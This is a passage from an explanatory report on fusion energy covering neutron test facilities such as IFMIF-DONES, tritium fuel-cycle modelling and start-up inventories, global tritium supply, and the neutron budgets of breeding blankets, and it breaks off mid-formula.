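The accelerator is the harder part. The prototype, called LIPAc, is supposed to bring 125 milliamperes of deuterons to 9 MeV in a continuous beam, which nobody has done before. It produced its first deuteron beam in March 2019. The most demanding test so far, which ended in June 2024, reached about 119 milliamperes at 5 MeV. The beam was on only 8.75% of the time, in 3.5-millisecond pulses, and the run lasted about a minute. Average beam power was 40 to 45 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of what IFMIF-DONES needs. The couplers that feed radio waves into the accelerator had overheated when the team tried to run them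 for longer, and they now limit any further increase.

LIPAc has since gained the superconducting section that should raise the energy to 9 MeV, and it reached its full length of 36 metres in April 2026, nearly two decades after work on it began. Beams should return by March 2027 and continue for at least three years, according to *Europe and Japan reach full accelerator configuration at LIPAc* (2026) by Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER. Barcelo, writing for the same body, quotes a project member who expects these runs to provide feedback for completing the IFMIF-DONES accelerator design. Some of that feedback will arrive during construction in Spain, and even successful runs at 9 MeV would leave the step to 40 MeV untested at this current.

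Funding for IFMIF-DONES is mostly in place. The European Commission has approved €202 million, around 25% of the total according to La Moncloa's *The European Commission invests €202 million for the IFMIF-DONES particle accelerator* (2025), which implies a project cost of about €800 million. Spain is paying 55% of construction, and Croatia and Japan 5% each, according to Fusion for Energy's *The foundations of IFMIF-DONES facility are laid*. Italy has also joined. The Commission made its contribution conditional on Spain securing full funding and a legal framework, and Foro Nuclear's *The EU invests €202 million in the IFMIF-DONES accelerator in Granada, Spain* (2025) confirms that Spain met both conditions.

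Construction of IFMIF-DONES officially began in March 2023, but for three years crews worked only on auxiliary buildings. The town council granted a building permit for the main facility on 16 June 2026 (IFMIF-DONES, 2026), and site preparation and earthworks for the main building started in August (Nova Ciencia, *El Comité de Gobierno del IFMIF-Dones se reúne en Escúzar*, 2026). The equipment is further along. In May 2026, *Overview of the DONES Programme* (Ibarra, Torregrosa-Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a detailed design under way and some components already in production.

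### Neutron sources that burn tritium

A volumetric neutron source (VNS) would produce neutrons from fusion reactions across a space large enough to test whole components. EUROfusion, the consortium that coordinates European fusion research, is designing one as a small tokamak. *Progress in the concept development of the VNS* (Bachmann, Siccinio and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with a major radius of 2.67 metres and 38 megawatts of fusion power.

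The tokamak needs much less from its plasma than a power plant does. Injectors would fire deuterium atoms at 120,000 electronvolts into a plasma that is about 83% tritium. Many fusions would happen when a fast deuterium nucleus from the beam hits a slower tritium nucleus, so the plasma wouldn't have to be hot and dense enough to supply most of the reactions by itself. JET, a tokamak in Britain, has already used this method. The heating systems would deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma, for a Q of about 0.8, and the plant would draw 165 megawatts of electricity. The machine could still be useful for testing blankets, even though it could never sell power.

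The machine's weakness is that it would deliver a neutron dose slowly. Neutrons would bring 0.47 megawatts per square metre to the wall and cause 3.6 dpa in steel per year at full power. Bachmann and colleagues also expect the machine to consume less than 1 kg of tritium a year. Running continuously at 38 megawatts would burn about 2.1 kg, so the machine would run less than half the time and take roughly twelve years to reach 20 dpa. It would suit tests of whether a blanket leaks, breeds tritium and survives its first few dpa. IFMIF-DONES would remain better for testing steel at 50 dpa.

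Engineers first proposed a source like this in 1995. Bachmann (2025) explains that EUROfusion left it out of the European programme partly because ITER was going to test blankets. However, ITER's first phase will now produce far fewer neutrons than planned. The Kurchatov Institute in Russia has worked since 2010 on two similar tokamaks, DEMO-FNS and FNS-ST, which would combine fusion with fission.

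The United States is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, the Department of Energy offered $6 million for three to six preliminary design studies of volumetric sources. The department considers designs with fewer than 10¹⁴ neutrons per second or test spaces under 10 cm unlikely to be competitive (DOE, 2026). That neutron rate is low for work on materials, since EUROfusion's tokamak would emit more than 100,000 times as many neutrons per second.

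Private sources already exist near that lower limit. The American company SHINE reports a rate of 50 trillion fusion reactions per second for its FLARE system in *Our Neutron Source Is Enabling Breakthrough Fusion Research at UW-Madison*, and calls it the brightest steady source of its kind. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for steel of about 10 dpa for each megawatt-year of fusion neutrons per square metre. By that rule, if FLARE's neutrons spread evenly in all directions, a steel sample 10 cm away would need more than a century to reach 1 dpa. The University of Wisconsin–Madison is using the source for blanket experiments, which suit it because they need only enough neutrons to measure.

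| Source | Neutrons per second | Damage to steel | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFMIF-DONES | 10¹⁷ | 8 to 14 dpa a year, in small samples | Main building begun |
| EUROfusion's tokamak | about 10¹⁹ | 3.6 dpa per full-power year, over whole components | Conceptual design |
| SHINE's FLARE | 5 × 10¹³ | about 0.01 dpa a year at 10 cm | Running |

IFMIF-DONES has fewer neutrons than the tokamak but concentrates them on a few hundred cubic centimetres, which is why its samples age faster.

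### Will the data arrive before the plants?

In early 2024, Fusion for Energy thought that IFMIF-DONES could be operational by 2034. If it starts on time at full power, the first samples would reach 20 dpa in 2036 or 2037 and 50 dpa a year later. Technicians would then have to remove the radioactive samples and test them in shielded rooms. Given LIPAc's history, this schedule seems more likely to be delayed than brought forward.

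Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants ARC to run in the early 2030s, before IFMIF-DONES has irradiated any samples, so its engineers will have to choose materials using fission data, ion beams and models. To save time, the company is working with Oak Ridge on tungsten samples that the laboratory's fission reactor had already irradiated.

Britain's prototype power plant, STEP, has a better chance of using the results because its first plasma is due in the early 2040s. But a plant's designers must choose its materials years before it starts. UKAEA's timeline places the materials that take longest to procure before IFMIF-DONES opens, and those with short lead times after. The facility's results could therefore influence some parts of STEP but come too late for others.

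The European Commission hopes to fill part of this gap. Its first fusion strategy, published in December 2026, proposes two pilot facilities for testing and validation, one for magnetic fusion and one for inertial fusion, which includes the laser approach. Both would be operating by the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026). Interested member states and industry would pay for them, while the Commission would support the design work and manage site selection. The Fusion Industry Association, which represents private developers, welcomed the strategy but wants any new public facility to serve industrial needs and not compete with commercial fusion. The schedule looks very ambitious for facilities that still need designs, sites and funding.

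### Starting with a low-dose blanket

Some designers would not wait for complete data. Europe, for example, plans to replace DEMO's first blanket after only 20 dpa. The blanket would then need evidence only up to that dose, and experience with it could improve its successor.

An early plant will probably run rarely, so its materials will accumulate damage slowly. A blanket that would reach 20 dpa in 14 months at 70% availability would take more than four years at 20%. Operators may spend those years fixing pumps, magnets and heating systems while the steel stays well below its limit.

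The plant would also test materials under a combination of conditions that no other facility offers. UKAEA wants to place surveillance samples in STEP to learn how the real environment affects materials and to develop methods of monitoring and repair. Fission operators already do something similar by hanging pieces of vessel steel closer to the reactor core than the vessel itself, so the samples age faster and operators get years of warning. This works less well for a fusion wall because nothing can sit closer to the plasma than the wall. Samples at the spot with the most neutrons would age only somewhat faster than the rest of the wall.

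Helium is the main technical risk at low dose. In Oak Ridge's nickel experiment, extra hardening appeared at roughly the helium level that the first wall would reach by 20 dpa, but in implantation tests it appeared only at more than twice that level. If the Oak Ridge result applies to blanket steel, 20 dpa of fusion neutrons could be noticeably worse for the steel than 20 dpa in a fission reactor, and the first blanket would have less margin than the fission data suggest.

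A successful first blanket would also provide little evidence about how the second will perform. Swelling can stay negligible up to some dose and then grow steadily, and helium can collect at grain boundaries for years before they weaken. Steel that looks sound at 20 dpa might be close to either change. Designers would still need samples irradiated to 50 dpa, either from IFMIF-DONES or from pieces left in the plant through several blanket changes.

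Mistakes first discovered in the plant would be hard to diagnose and slow to fix. Blanket modules made of the same steel and exposed to similar doses could start to fail at around the same time, and a single coolant leak into the plasma chamber would stop operation. Engineers would then have to work out whether neutrons, heat, corrosion or a bad weld had caused the leak. They would have to do this from damaged, radioactive parts that had not been kept at controlled temperatures, as they would be in a test module. Each attempt at a better blanket would take years to design, make, install and irradiate.

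The danger depends on when the plant starts. STEP could open with fusion-like data up to 20 dpa if IFMIF-DONES stays close to schedule. If ARC stays on schedule, its first components will receive these doses of fusion neutrons before any test sample has.

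## How much tritium does a plant need, to start and to keep running?

A fusion plant's blanket will not have made any tritium when the plant opens, so the owner must get the first supply elsewhere. The plant must then recover and replace tritium quickly enough to keep running. Both needs depend heavily on how much tritium passes through the plasma without burning.

### The fuel loop

Injectors fire pellets of frozen deuterium and tritium into the plasma, and valves let in more gas at its edge. A small part of the tritium fuses, and the rest leaves through the divertor pumps with the helium.

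Meschini, Ferry and colleagues (2023) follow the fuel from there in *Modeling and analysis of the tritium fuel cycle*. A clean-up system removes helium and other gases in about 20 minutes. Isotope separation then sorts ordinary hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and takes most of the four hours they allow for processing. Metal beds absorb the tritium and store it until injection. New tritium from the blanket arrives more slowly, because extracting it from the lithium compound may take a day.

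Direct recycling could shorten the fuel loop by sending up to 90% of the unburnt fuel straight back to storage without isotope separation. It uses a thin metal foil in the exhaust line that lets hydrogen isotopes through but not helium. Nobody has yet done this at the scale of a power plant.

Four hours is also much faster than the 24 hours that an earlier experiment, the Tritium Systems Test Assembly, took to process its tritium. One analysis for DEMO assumes 80 minutes. H3AT, a tritium loop that UKAEA and the energy company Eni are building in England, should provide a better test. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) expects it to be the largest facility of its kind when it is finished in 2028.

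### Why low burn efficiency hurts

Tritium burn efficiency is the fraction of injected tritium that fuses before the pumps remove it. If the efficiency is ε, the injectors must supply 1/ε atoms for each one that burns, and the pumps remove the other (1 − ε)/ε. At an efficiency of 1%, the plant recirculates 99 unburnt atoms for each one that burns.

Each trip loses a little tritium to leaks and to the walls of pipes and vessels. If the loop loses a fraction f per pass, the blanket must make an extra f(1 − ε)/ε atoms for each one burned. A loss of one in a thousand has these effects:

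| Burn efficiency | Unburnt atoms per atom burned | Addition to the required TBR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 277 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.01 |

Designers expect the tritium breeding ratio (TBR) of a real blanket to reach 1.1 or 1.2 at best, so adding 0.1 to the required ratio could use up the whole margin. Meschini and colleagues assume a smaller loss, one part in ten thousand for each component, but they warn that their results depend strongly on this assumption.

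The blanket must also replace tritium that decays, about 5.5% of the stock each year, and build up a surplus if the plant is to supply others. A simple yearly balance puts these needs together:

required TBR ≈ 1 + f(1 − ε)/ε + (λI + G) / (A B)

Here I is the tritium on site, λ is the fraction of it that decays each year (5.5%), and G is the surplus wanted each year. B is the tritium the plant would burn in a year of uninterrupted running, and A is the plant's availability. Because A is in the denominator, low availability raises the required ratio.

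A 3-gigawatt plant would burn 168 kg of tritium in a year of continuous full-power operation. Suppose it holds 11 kg, must double that stock in five years, burns 2% of the tritium it injects and loses one atom in a thousand per pass. It then needs a TBR of about 1.08 at 50% availability, 1.10 at 30% and 1.22 at 10%, the last of which is probably more than any blanket can deliver.

### The inventory of a 525-megawatt plant

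Meschini and colleagues modelled a plant based on an early ARC design with 525 megawatts of fusion power. It burns about 80 g of tritium a day. At a burn efficiency of 1%, the injectors must supply 8 kg a day, or about 335 g an hour. If processing takes four hours, the exhaust system holds about 1.3 kg at any time. The blanket and its extraction system hold about 90 g more. The plant therefore needs roughly 1.4 kg before its own breeding can sustain it.

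The full calculation treats each part of the loop as a tank. If a tank holds an amount I of tritium, and an atom stays in it for an average time τ, then

dI/dt = inflow + tritium bred there − I/τ − losses and decay.

In their simplest example, Meschini and colleagues use two tanks and a store, with numbers close to those above. The store begins with 1.5 kg. The exhaust system takes up most of this within half a day, and the store reaches its lowest point, about 140 g by their equations, after 2.7 days. With a TBR of 1.08, the store then grows by about 6 g a day and would take about 15 months of uninterrupted running to reach 3 kg.

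With a burn efficiency of 2%, 70% availability and direct recycling of 30% of the exhaust, their more detailed model gives a start-up inventory of 1.14 kg. Most of this is a reserve that would keep the plasma burning for a day if a quarter of the fuel system failed. The injectors use 4 kg a day at 2% burn efficiency, so the reserve is 1 kg. With one-hour processing, direct recycling of 70% of the exhaust and no reserve, the plant could start with less than 200 g.

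In the worst case, burn efficiency is 0.5%, availability is 50% and there is no direct recycling. The plant then needs 5.4 kg of tritium to start and a TBR of 1.35 to double its stock in two years. It could start but would probably never become self-sufficient.

Availability has little effect on the start-up inventory, because the plant's tritium stock reaches its lowest point within days, too soon for much of it to decay. Availability matters over the following years, when the plant has to rebuild that stock.

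### Why two similar models lead to different conclusions

*Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle*, a 2021 review by Abdou and colleagues, set out the model that Meschini and colleagues adapted. The review concludes that a plant needs a burn efficiency above 2%, processing in one to four hours and availability above 50% to be reasonably confident of self-sufficiency. With an efficiency of 1 to 2%, self-sufficiency is possible if availability exceeds 30%. A 3-gigawatt plant with 2% efficiency and four-hour processing would need about 11 kg of tritium to start. With 5% efficiency and one-hour processing, it would need less than 5 kg.

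Meschini and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They find that ARC and Britain's STEP could be self-sufficient with a burn efficiency of only 0.5 to 1% if availability exceeds 70%, processing takes less than four hours and the plant recycles at least 30% of its exhaust directly. They describe this range of conditions as narrow but achievable.

The two sets of conditions differ less than the conclusions suggest. Meschini and colleagues accept a lower burn efficiency but require higher availability. They think ARC can achieve it because its magnets can be taken apart and its liquid blanket does not suffer structural damage, which should make repairs quicker. Abdou and colleagues expect early plants to fail often and take months to repair. Much of the disagreement is therefore about maintenance, and there is no evidence yet from a working plant to settle it.

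Plant size explains most of the difference in start-up inventory. Abdou and colleagues found that the inventory rises linearly with fusion power. Scaling their 11 kg down to 525 megawatts gives 1.9 kg, not far above the 1.14 kg that Meschini and colleagues calculated for the same burn efficiency and processing time.

The studies also differ on what burn efficiency to expect. Abdou and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the share of injected tritium that enters the plasma by the share of that tritium that burns. They expect less than 25% of injected tritium to enter the plasma in DEMO. For ITER, they estimate that about 0.36% of the tritium in the plasma would burn if all the injected fuel were half tritium. According to Meschini and colleagues, DEMO would need an unachievable TBR of 1.82 if both figures applied to it.

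Whyte, Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues (2023), in *Tritium burn efficiency in deuterium–tritium magnetic fusion*, object that this treats a tritium atom as if it had one chance to burn before the pumps removed it. In fact, atoms bounce between the divertor plates and the nearby plasma hundreds or thousands of times before they burn or leave. Whyte and colleagues therefore calculate the efficiency from the exhaust. Each tritium atom that burns makes one helium atom, and in steady running the pumps must remove helium as fast as the plasma makes it. If the divertor gas contains h helium atoms per atom of fuel, half of the fuel is tritium, and the pumps remove helium Σ times as fast as fuel, then

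burn efficiency = 2hΣ / (1 + 2hΣ).

This changes the efficiency that designers might expect, but not how a given efficiency affects the fuel cycle. Suppose there are 5.5 helium nuclei for every 100 fuel nuclei in the core, and that Σ is 1. If the helium-to-fuel ratio in the divertor is a tenth of the ratio in the core, the efficiency is about 1%. Experiments on several tokamaks found divertor ratios between 50% and 100% of the core ratio, which would give an efficiency of 5 to 10%. But none of those machines had a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion, so a power plant could behave differently.

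High burn efficiency reduces fusion power because helium takes the place of fuel in the core. Power falls as (1 − 2d)², where d is the number of helium nuclei per electron, so the plasma loses 19% of its power when d is 5%. Meschini and colleagues estimate that a burn efficiency of 10% would reduce fusion power by about 30% with ordinary pumps, but by only 10% if the pumps removed helium three times as fast as fuel. Better pumps might therefore improve the fuel supply as much as a better blanket would.

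*Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) proposes another way around the trade-off, which is to use less tritium in the fuel and align the spins of the nuclei so that they fuse more readily.

### Gas at the edge of the plasma

Meschini and Moscheni have since compared data from existing and planned tokamaks and stellarators, and found that gas puffing exceeds core fuelling about tenfold. Operators puff gas into the edge of the plasma to cool the plasma before it strikes the divertor plates, and very little of that gas reaches the core. This finding contradicts the assumption in earlier fuel-cycle models, including the one from 2023, that most of the fuel enters as pellets.

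If half of the puffed gas is tritium, the loop has to handle about eleven times as much tritium as the pellets contain. A plant that burned 2% of the tritium in its pellets would then burn less than 0.2% of all the tritium injected. If it also lost one tritium atom in a thousand on each pass, the required TBR would rise by more than 0.5.

Operators could puff deuterium and keep the tritium for the pellets. Abdou and colleagues had already suggested this for ITER and estimated that it would raise the burn fraction from 0.36% to between 1.8 and 3.6%. But the exhaust would then contain much more deuterium than tritium, and direct recycling would return that mixture to the injectors without separating it. The core would get too little tritium, and Meschini and Moscheni estimate that fusion power would fall by about 10%. Operators could instead puff less fuel and cool the edge with more of another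 gas, but this would contaminate the core.

A 10% loss would reduce a plant's income, but the plant could still run. The result is a more serious problem for the 2023 window, which depended on direct recycling and was calculated without this loss.

The models also account poorly for tritium trapped in the machine. Delaporte-Mathurin, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed tritium fuel cycle modelling workflow for fusion reactors*, rebuilt the 525-megawatt model in open-source software and got nearly the same results, which confirms the arithmetic but not the assumptions. The model uses a single average time for tritium to stay in each component. This captures little of how tritium moves through solid metal, where it can lodge in defects, including those that neutrons create. Meschini and colleagues cite work on a water-cooled blanket in which ignoring such traps underestimated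 the tritium in the structural material by 14 to 35%, and in the tungsten of the first wall by a factor of 4.5.

Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues also replaced one of the simple tanks with a physical model of a column that bubbles gas through liquid lithium-lead to extract tritium. A column 3 metres high removed only about 10% of the tritium per pass. This may be enough, because the liquid passes through the column repeatedly. In the 2023 model, cutting the extraction efficiency from 95% to 40% raised the required TBR only from 1.15 to 1.16. For a version of STEP with a liquid lithium blanket, efficiency began to matter a great deal below about 10%. If tritium also stayed in that blanket for ten days, the start-up inventory could reach 21 kg.

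### Why start-up estimates differ so much

Cohen and colleagues give the smallest estimate, 0.426 g of tritium per megawatt for a ship engine, not counting any reserve. That comes to 55 g at 130 megawatts, their smallest useful size, and about 109 g at roughly twice that power. Most of the tritium would be in the isotope separation system.

| Estimate | Fusion power | Conditions | Start-up inventory |
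|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 130 MW | No reserve | 55 g |
| Meschini and colleagues | 525 MW | 2% burned, 1 hour, no reserve | Under 200 g |
| Meschini and colleagues | 525 MW | 2% burned, 4 hours, reserve | 1.14 kg |
| Meschini and colleagues | 525 MW | 0.5% burned, 4 hours, reserve | 5.4 kg |
| Abdou and colleagues | 3,000 MW | 5% burned, 1 hour | Under 5 kg |
| Abdou and colleagues | 3,000 MW | 2% burned, 4 hours | About 11 kg |

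The largest figure is 200 times the smallest, but it is for a plant 23 times as powerful. Per megawatt, the figures differ by a factor of about nine, which differences in burn efficiency, processing time and reserves can easily explain.

Estimates of how much tritium a plant needs vary widely, even for plants of the same size. *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D* (2018), a conference abstract, found published figures from less than 1 kg to almost 20 kg for a plant of about 2 gigawatts. Thea Energy's *Outlining Tritium Fuel Cycle Design and Modeling* (2025) gives 0.2 to 16 kg for a single design, the company's planned Helios stellarator, as its engineers vary one assumption at a time. One of the main uncertainties is how long a particle stays in the plasma, which they estimate at 1 to 17 seconds.

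The size of the reserve is partly a commercial choice. Abdou and colleagues consider even a 24-hour reserve unacceptable for a large plant because it requires too much tritium. They would rather make the fuel system so reliable that a few hours' supply is enough. A small plant can keep a longer reserve, but this only helps when the fuel system fails, since a broken magnet or blanket would stop the plant anyway.

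Cost studies mostly leave this expense out. *Too cheap to meter* (2026) reviewed cost projections for fusion plants and found only one that included a figure for start-up tritium, about 200 g per reactor. That amount is possible for a compact machine with fast processing and no reserve, but very optimistic for a plant of several gigawatts.

### Where the first tritium would come from

Heavy-water fission reactors are currently the only commercial source of tritium, according to Coleman and Kovari's *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D from heavy water reactors*. These reactors slow their neutrons with water made from deuterium, and some of the deuterium captures a neutron and becomes tritium. Most of the supply comes from Canada's CANDU reactors. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025) gives a yield of about 130 g a year per gigawatt.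 Replacing the 56 kg that a gigawatt of fusion burns in a year would take about 430 gigawatts of these reactors, so they can supply a fusion plant's start-up tritium but not its regular fuel.

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, puts Canada's maximum tritium production at 2 kg a year and the price at $30,000 per gram. A stock of 27 kg loses about 1.5 kg a year to decay. At 36 kg, decay would cancel out production of 2 kg a year, so the stock would stop growing even if nobody used any.

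Estimates of the tritium stock differ, partly because some count only Canada's. RSIS gives about 20 kg worldwide, and Whyte and colleagues give 35 kg. Meschini and colleagues expect the Canadian supply to peak at about 27 kg in 2027, or up to 40 kg if South Korea, Romania and others add theirs. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, put the commercial stock at around 30 kg, with a peak before 2030. They are sceptical of tritium and favour fusion reactions that make no neutrons, but on the stock and its peak they agree with researchers who want to use tritium.

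ITER, the largest planned user of tritium, should begin burning it in the late 2030s. Meschini and colleagues expect ITER to use 12.3 kg over its lifetime, leaving about 15 kg for power plants that start after 2050. ITER's reduced first phase may need less tritium, but delaying its use doesn't save much because stored tritium decays.

Coleman and Kovari are more pessimistic and calculate that only 7.4 kg of tritium from Ontario's reactors might be available for a demonstration plant in 2055. That is not enough to start the 3-gigawatt plant that needs 11 kg. Several countries may also want to start such plants in the same decade.

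The outlook for supply has improved since then. Science|Business' *UK and Canada team solve nuclear fusion fuel shortage* reports that Canada is refurbishing many of its CANDU reactors, which could keep them running until the 2070s. Romania has signed a $200 million contract for a plant to extract tritium from one of its own CANDU reactors. RSIS still expects Canadian production to decline as smaller light-water reactors replace some of the older CANDUs.

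Getting start-up tritium is easiest for a company that builds a small plant early. The 1.14 kg for a 525-megawatt plant would cost about $34 million at the present price, and the company could buy it before ITER needs the tritium. *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), an American research plan, suggests 1 to 2 kg for a pilot plant and warns that this tritium will be extremely expensive. An 11 kg start-up inventory would cost $330 million at the present price, but buying that much would probably raise the price.

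Other fission reactors could make more tritium. Nuclear Engineering International lists several methods from a British study, including putting lithium or boron in the coolant and boron in the control rods. The United States already makes tritium for nuclear weapons by placing lithium rods in an ordinary power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee, and such a reactor can produce about 1 kg a year. That would be enough to start a small fusion plant every year or so, but tritium's military uses would complicate any commercial scheme.

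In the long run, new plants will have to get their first tritium from older ones, so modellers include a doubling time, the time a plant takes to build up enough surplus to double its original stock. The 525-megawatt plant needs a TBR of 1.113 to double its stock in one year, or 1.067 to do so in two. Meschini and colleagues doubt that the first plants need to double their stock so quickly, since the median fission plant completed in 2021 took more than seven years to build. *Multiscale Assessment of Tritium Behavior in Preliminary Fusion Pilot Plant Design* (2026) drops the surplus requirement for Tokamak Energy's planned ST-E1, which would make tritium only for itself. This makes a first plant easier to build, but a second would still need tritium from elsewhere to start.

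### Starting on deuterium alone

A plant could in principle make its own start-up tritium by running on deuterium. Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in two ways, which are about equally likely:

D + D → T + p

D + D → ³He + n

The first reaction makes tritium directly. The second releases a neutron, which can make tritium in the blanket.

A plant running on deuterium alone would make tritium slowly. According to Whyte and colleagues, deuterium and tritium react about a hundred times as readily as other fusion fuels at the temperatures that experiments have reached. Pure deuterium has twice as many pairs that can react as a half-and-half mixture of deuterium and tritium, so the plasma would have about 2% as many reactions at the same density and temperature. If every reaction led to one tritium atom, a plant that normally burns 80 g of tritium a day would make at most 1.6 g a day. At that rate,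 it would need four months to collect 200 g and two years to collect 1.14 kg.

The plasma would also be hard to keep hot. These reactions are rarer and release less energy, so fusion power would fall from 525 megawatts to about 2. External heating would have to supply nearly all of the plasma's heat, and the plant would buy electricity instead of selling it.

Lost electricity sales alone would make starting without tritium uneconomic. Meschini and colleagues assume a net output of 200 megawatts of electricity and a price of 12.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would bring in about $620,000 a day. The 1.6 g of tritium made each day would be worth $48,000. Tritium would have to cost nearly $390,000 per gram, thirteen times its present price, to make up for the lost sales. *Too cheap to meter* also describes starting without tritium as possible in theory but impractical.

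Deuterium could still be useful if tritium were unavailable at any price, or for a plant that processed its fuel so quickly that it needed only 100 or 200 g of tritium. Operators are also likely to test a new machine with deuterium before adding tritium, and they could keep the small amount of tritium those tests produce.

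## Can a breeding blanket make enough tritium?

Designers mostly aim for a blanket with a tritium breeding ratio (TBR) of about 1.1, or 110 tritium atoms for every 100 fusion neutrons. Nobody has built one yet. Such a blanket is physically possible, but the margin is small, and the plant must also extract the tritium from the blanket.

### From one neutron to more than one tritium atom

Lithium has two natural isotopes, and both can make tritium:

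n + ⁶Li → T + ⁴He + 4.8 MeV

n + ⁷Li → T + ⁴He + n − 2.5 MeV

Lithium-6 reacts most readily with slow neutrons. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross-section, the effective target area of a nucleus, measured in barns. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (Ward, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) gives a cross-section of about 1,000 barns for lithium-6 and slow neutrons, but only 0.3 barns for lithium-7 and neutrons of 5 to 14 MeV. Natural lithium is only 7.5% lithium-6, so most designs use lithium enriched in lithium-6.

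The lithium-6 reaction uses up the neutron, so lithium-6 alone could make at most one tritium atom per fusion, and any lost neutron would push the ratio below 1. Lithium-7 releases a slower neutron along with the tritium, and that neutron can then react with lithium-6. But the lithium-7 reaction absorbs energy, so only fast neutrons can cause it, and they soon slow down.

Most blankets therefore include beryllium or lead as a neutron multiplier. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL, 2026) rates these two the best because they readily release a second neutron and absorb few themselves. A neutron needs about 1.8 MeV to free a second one from beryllium and about 7 MeV to free one from lead, so lead must sit where the neutrons are still fast.

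### A neutron budget

A lithium-bearing layer several metres thick that surrounded the plasma without gaps could reach a TBR of about 2, according to *Diagnostic systems in DEMO* (2014). A real blanket is much thinner, contains a lot of steel and has openings for the divertor, heating systems and instruments.

The budget below follows 100 fusion neutrons through such a blanket. It uses round numbers for illustration; engineers get the real ones by simulating each design in detail. It ignores tritium from lithium-7, which adds little when the lithium is highly enriched in lithium-6.

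| Step | Change | Neutrons left |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion reactions | | 100 |
| Loss through the divertor and ports | −12 | 88 |
| Multiplication in beryllium or lead | +60 | 148 |
| Capture in steel, tungsten and other materials | −25 | 123 |
| Escape through the back of the blanket | −10 | 113 |

Lithium-6 captures the remaining 113 neutrons, for a TBR of 1.13. Without the openings, the same blanket would reach 1.28. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025), which describes Thea Energy's stellarator, gives a similar TBR of 1.3, calculated for a blanket of uniformly mixed materials with no openings. The designers expect a more realistic calculation to give a lower TBR and consider a final value of 1.1 sufficient.

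Small design changes can use up the margin. Ward and colleagues cite studies in which each centimetre of steel in the first wall lowers the TBR by 7 to 10%, so one extra centimetre would reduce 1.13 to between 1.02 and 1.05. *Diagnostic systems in DEMO* estimates that thickening the tungsten armour from 2 to 20 mm would lower the TBR by about 15%, which would reduce 1.13 to 0.96. Adding a second divertor instead would lower it by about 20%, to 0.90. A thicker wall takes longer to erode away, so the plant's owners may have to choose between replacing a thin wall often and making too little tritium.

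Instruments also take up space that the blanket could use. ITER has large ports filled with instruments, but *Diagnostic systems in DEMO* describes such ports as unfeasible for DEMO. Its operators would have to observe the plasma through very narrow openings or from behind the blanket. They would therefore know less about the plasma than ITER's operators, even though they need to control it more reliably.

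Packer, of UKAEA, explains that designers should also set the target for the calculated TBR above the required ratio, to allow for uncertain nuclear data and imperfect models. If a plant needs a TBR of 1.05 and the calculation could be 5% too high, the target should be about 1.10.

How much margin a TBR of 1.13 leaves depends on the fuel cycle. *Breeder blanket and tritium fuel cycle feasibility of the Infinity Two* puts the required ratio for a planned private stellarator below 1.05, while Ward and colleagues assume about 1.2. Aiming much higher also causes problems, because surplus tritium accumulates and leaks through the plant. Operators could adjust the TBR of a liquid breeder by changing the proportion of lithium-6, but with solid pebbles they would mostly have to accept whatever ratio the blanket delivered.

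### Getting the tritium out

Tritium is hard to contain because hydrogen atoms dissolve in hot metal and pass through it, a process called permeation. For many metals, the concentration c of dissolved tritium follows Sieverts' law:

c = K √p

Here p is the pressure of tritium gas at the surface, and K depends on the metal and its temperature. Because of the square root, cutting the pressure a hundredfold reduces the dissolved tritium only tenfold, and the leak by roughly the same factor. An extraction system therefore has to lower the pressure a great deal to prevent much leakage, and designers also want coatings that block tritium. The four main types of blanket each handle this differently.

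**Ceramic pebbles cooled by helium.** Steel boxes hold pebbles of lithium ceramic and of beryllium. In the version Korea and Europe are developing for ITER, helium coolant at 80 times atmospheric pressure enters at 300 °C and leaves at 500 °C. A separate, slower stream of helium with 0.1% hydrogen flows between the pebbles. Tritium diffuses to the surface of the ceramic, where hydrogen takes its place, and the slower stream carries the tritium out.

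This blanket has the greatest breeding potential of the designs under study for DEMO, according to *Training and Upgrading Tokamak Power Plants with Remountable Superconducting Magnets*. It also avoids liquid-metal corrosion and magnetic drag. But tritium can permeate from the pebble bed into the main helium coolant, and beryllium traps some of the tritium that forms inside it. The lithium in the pebbles also burns up gradually, and operators can't top it up without replacing the blanket.

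The **water-cooled lithium-lead** blanket uses a molten alloy of about 16% lithium and 84% lead, by atom count, as both breeder and multiplier. Pressurised water in steel tubes carries away the heat. The water also slows and absorbs neutrons, so this blanket shields the magnets better than the pebble design but breeds less tritium. Hernández (2023), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the alloy's drawbacks as weight, a melting point of about 235 °C, the formation of radioactive polonium and a moderate reaction with water.

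Tritium barely dissolves in lithium-lead, so even a small amount creates enough pressure to push it through steel into the cooling water. Separating tritium from water is slow and expensive, so the plant has to extract it from the lithium-lead quickly, usually in a bubble column. In the model by Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues, the share removed per pass rises with the column's height, from at most about 2.5% at 1 metre to more than 13% at 5 metres. If a plant's only column stops while the plasma keeps running, tritium builds up in the blanket, but running two columns in parallel avoids this. Researchers at Italy's TRIEX-II facility have measured the efficiency of such a column, using deuterium in place of tritium.

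Lithium-lead also corrodes steel, and faster at higher temperatures. Dissolved metal can then settle in cooler parts of the loop and block them.

Liquid metals have another problem, magnetic drag. A metal moving across a magnetic field generates electric currents, and the field pushes on those currents in the direction opposite to the flow. The pump has to overcome a pressure drop per metre of roughly

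k σ v B²

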